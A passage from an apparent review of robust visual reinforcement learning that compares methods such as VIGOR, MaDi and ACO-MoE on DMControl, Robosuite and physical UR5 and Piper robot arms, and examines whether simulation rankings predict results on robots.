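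| Method | DMControl rank | Robosuite rank | Robosuite average | Open door | Lift cube | Fit nut | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 1 | 1 | 132 | 144 | 35 | 16 | 333 |
| SRM | 2 | 2 | 92 | 93 | 26 | 10 | 239 |
| SVEA | 3 | 3 | 83 | 76 | 21 | 12 | 223 |
| DreamerV3 | 6 | 4 | 64 | 35 | 24 | 3 | 195 |
| Dr. G | 8 | 5 | 54 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 201 |
| HRSSM | 5 | 6 | 45 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 167 |
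| DrQ-v2 | 7 | 7 | 41 | 8 | 27 | 1 | 129 |
| SimGRL | 4 | 8 | 40 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 137 |
| TD-MPC2 | 9 | 9 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 157 |

VIGOR had the highest return on every task, but the average depends heavily on peg insertion, where returns are much higher than on the other tasks. Peg insertion accounts for 63% of VIGOR's total return and 98% of TD-MPC2's. Returns don't measure how often the arm finished a task.

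VIGOR's lead over SRM also depends on how Park and colleagues average the episodes. It is 44% by the ordinary mean but only 16% by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters. Some of the lead therefore comes from a minority of very good episodes. The 95% confidence intervals for the interquartile means overlap.

Park and colleagues give exact scores by level only for VIGOR and its variants, on door opening and peg insertion.

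| Version | Easy | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 332 | 237 | 146 |
| Photographs blended into every image | 298 | 138 | 130 |
| No photographs | 134 | 113 | 93 |
| Without the two losses that match altered to unaltered images | 74 | 83 | 80 |

VIGOR's return falls by more than half from the easy level to the extreme level. Its lead over the version without the two losses shrinks from 258 points to 66.

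Blending photographs into half the images worked best on both benchmarks, but the ranking of the other two versions differed. On DMControl, as described earlier, using no photographs worked better than blending one into every image. On the two Robosuite tasks, using no photographs worked worse, with an average return of 113 compared with 189 for blending one into every image. A researcher who chose between these two versions on DMControl would therefore have picked the worse one for the robot arm.

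### A UR5 arm in front of a monitor

*MaDi* describes a test on a physical UR5, an industrial robot arm with six joints. A camera at the tip of the arm faces a monitor, and the arm has to move the camera towards a red circle that appears at a random place on the screen. The policy receives three camera images, the joint angles and speeds, and its previous action. Each episode lasts six seconds and has 150 steps.

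The reward is larger when the image contains more red pixels and when they are closer to its centre, up to 4 per step. All policies trained for 100,000 steps with a plain screen behind the circle and were then tested with five videos from DMControl-GB playing on the monitor. Each evaluation ran ten episodes, two per video, for each of a method's five training runs, giving 50 test episodes per method.

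The published results are rewards, not success rates. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 10% of an episode, when the arm should have reached the target.

| Method | Plain screen | Video | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaDi | 1.95 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 38% |
| SVEA | 1.18 ± 0.37 | 0.47 ± 0.14 | 40% |
| SAC | 1.38 ± 0.09 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 23% |
| RAD | 1.32 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 18% |

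MaDi earned the most reward with the videos playing, but MaDi and SVEA kept about the same share of their plain-screen reward. MaDi's lead over SVEA therefore comes from doing the task better even with a plain screen, and the results don't show that its mask made the policy less sensitive to the videos. Both methods kept a larger share than SAC and RAD, which rarely completed the task with a video playing.

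The arm also moved more slowly towards the target when videos played, whichever method controlled it. MaDi still often reached a good final position. It also did best in a version of the task that gave a reward only when the camera was close enough to the target.

The reward may add some error because the program identifies the target by its colour, so red objects in a video could also earn reward. This would affect all four methods, but not necessarily equally if they point the camera at different parts of the screen.

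### A Piper arm with blurred and dark images

Fang and colleagues tested ACO-MoE, their image-repair method, on a physical Piper arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. The controller was π0.5, a vision-language-action model they had fine-tuned on 193 human-operated demonstrations. They trained the repair network on frames from these demonstrations and artificially degraded copies of them. Unlike the DMControl version, this network returns the whole repaired image, including the background.

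A preliminary test measured how much each degradation changed the policy's predicted movements. Rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed the joint error by at most 8%, even at full strength. At full strength, motion blur raised it by 134% and low light by 117%, so the main trials used those two.

The arm had to put a cube in a blue box or a cup on a coaster. For the blur test, a program blurred the live camera images. For the darkness test, Fang and colleagues dimmed the room and added artificial noise. An operator judged whether each trial succeeded.

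| Condition | Cube, no repair | Cube, with repair | Cup, no repair | Cup, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Motion blur | 1/20 | 19/20 | 2/20 | 16/20 |
| Dim room and noise | 0/20 | 18/20 | 0/20 | 15/20 |

Across both tasks, repair raised success from 7.5% to 87.5% with blur and from 0% to 82.5% in the dim room. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With still stronger blur, a version trained with more weight on the gripper and task objects completed 19 of 20 cup trials, compared with none of 10 without repair.

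The dim-room result is stronger evidence than the blur result that the method works outside its training conditions. The network had learned only from artificially darkened images, whereas the same image operation produced the blur in both training and testing. Neither test used a new background, and no competing method ran on the arm.

On the arm, repair recovered 86% of the successes lost to blur, but in simulation it hardly helped against blur. When Fang and colleagues kept motion blur on throughout DMControl episodes, repair raised the average return only from 557 to 569, compared with 769 on clean images. In low light, it raised the return from 578 to 737. The arm's repair network was larger and worked with higher-resolution images, which may partly explain why repair worked better against blur there.

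### Do DMControl rankings carry over?

If a method's rank on DMControl predicted its rank on a robot arm, researchers could compare methods in simulation and test only the best ones on hardware. Few studies have run the same methods on both.

| Compared with DMControl | Methods on both | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Robosuite, four tasks | VIGOR and eight others | Mostly; the first three are the same |
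| Robosuite, door and cube | ACO-MoE and FTR | Yes |
| Simulated arm, peg in a box | SMG and its baselines | SMG is first on both |
| Simulated arm, pushing a cube | SODA with photographs or random convolution | No; convolution is slightly ahead with new colours on DMControl but far behind on the arm |
| Realistic ManiSkill | VIBES and DreamerV3 | No, but the difference on the arm is not significant |
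| Physical UR5 | MaDi, SVEA, RAD and SAC | The first two are the same |

The nine-method comparison by Park and colleagues is the most informative. Its two sets of ranks have a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. VIGOR's first place in both is weak evidence that rankings carry over in general, because researchers usually publish a new method when it does well on their chosen benchmarks. Without VIGOR, the correlation is 0.64.

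The rankings of the other methods on DMControl and Robosuite agree well at the top but not lower down. SimGRL falls from fourth on DMControl to eighth on Robosuite, where it rarely makes progress on the door task. The last three methods on Robosuite have almost the same average, so their order means little. DMControl rankings therefore seem to give some information about how methods perform on simulated robot arms, but they are not reliable enough to replace a test on the task itself.

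Two benchmarks may rank methods in the same order but show gaps of different sizes. ACO-MoE leads FTR by 5% on DMControl's video_hard test. On Robosuite with video backgrounds, Fang and colleagues report leads of 32% for opening a door and 71% for lifting a cube, although they used a different controller there.

There is too little evidence to tell whether rankings in simulation carry over to physical robots. The UR5 study is the only hardware comparison here with more than one competing method. *MaDi* also reports DMControl-GB scores for the same four methods, which rank MaDi, SVEA, RAD and SAC on video_easy. On the UR5, RAD and SAC swap places, but their scores are close. If the two rankings were unrelated, MaDi and SVEA would still come first and second on the UR5 one time in twelve.
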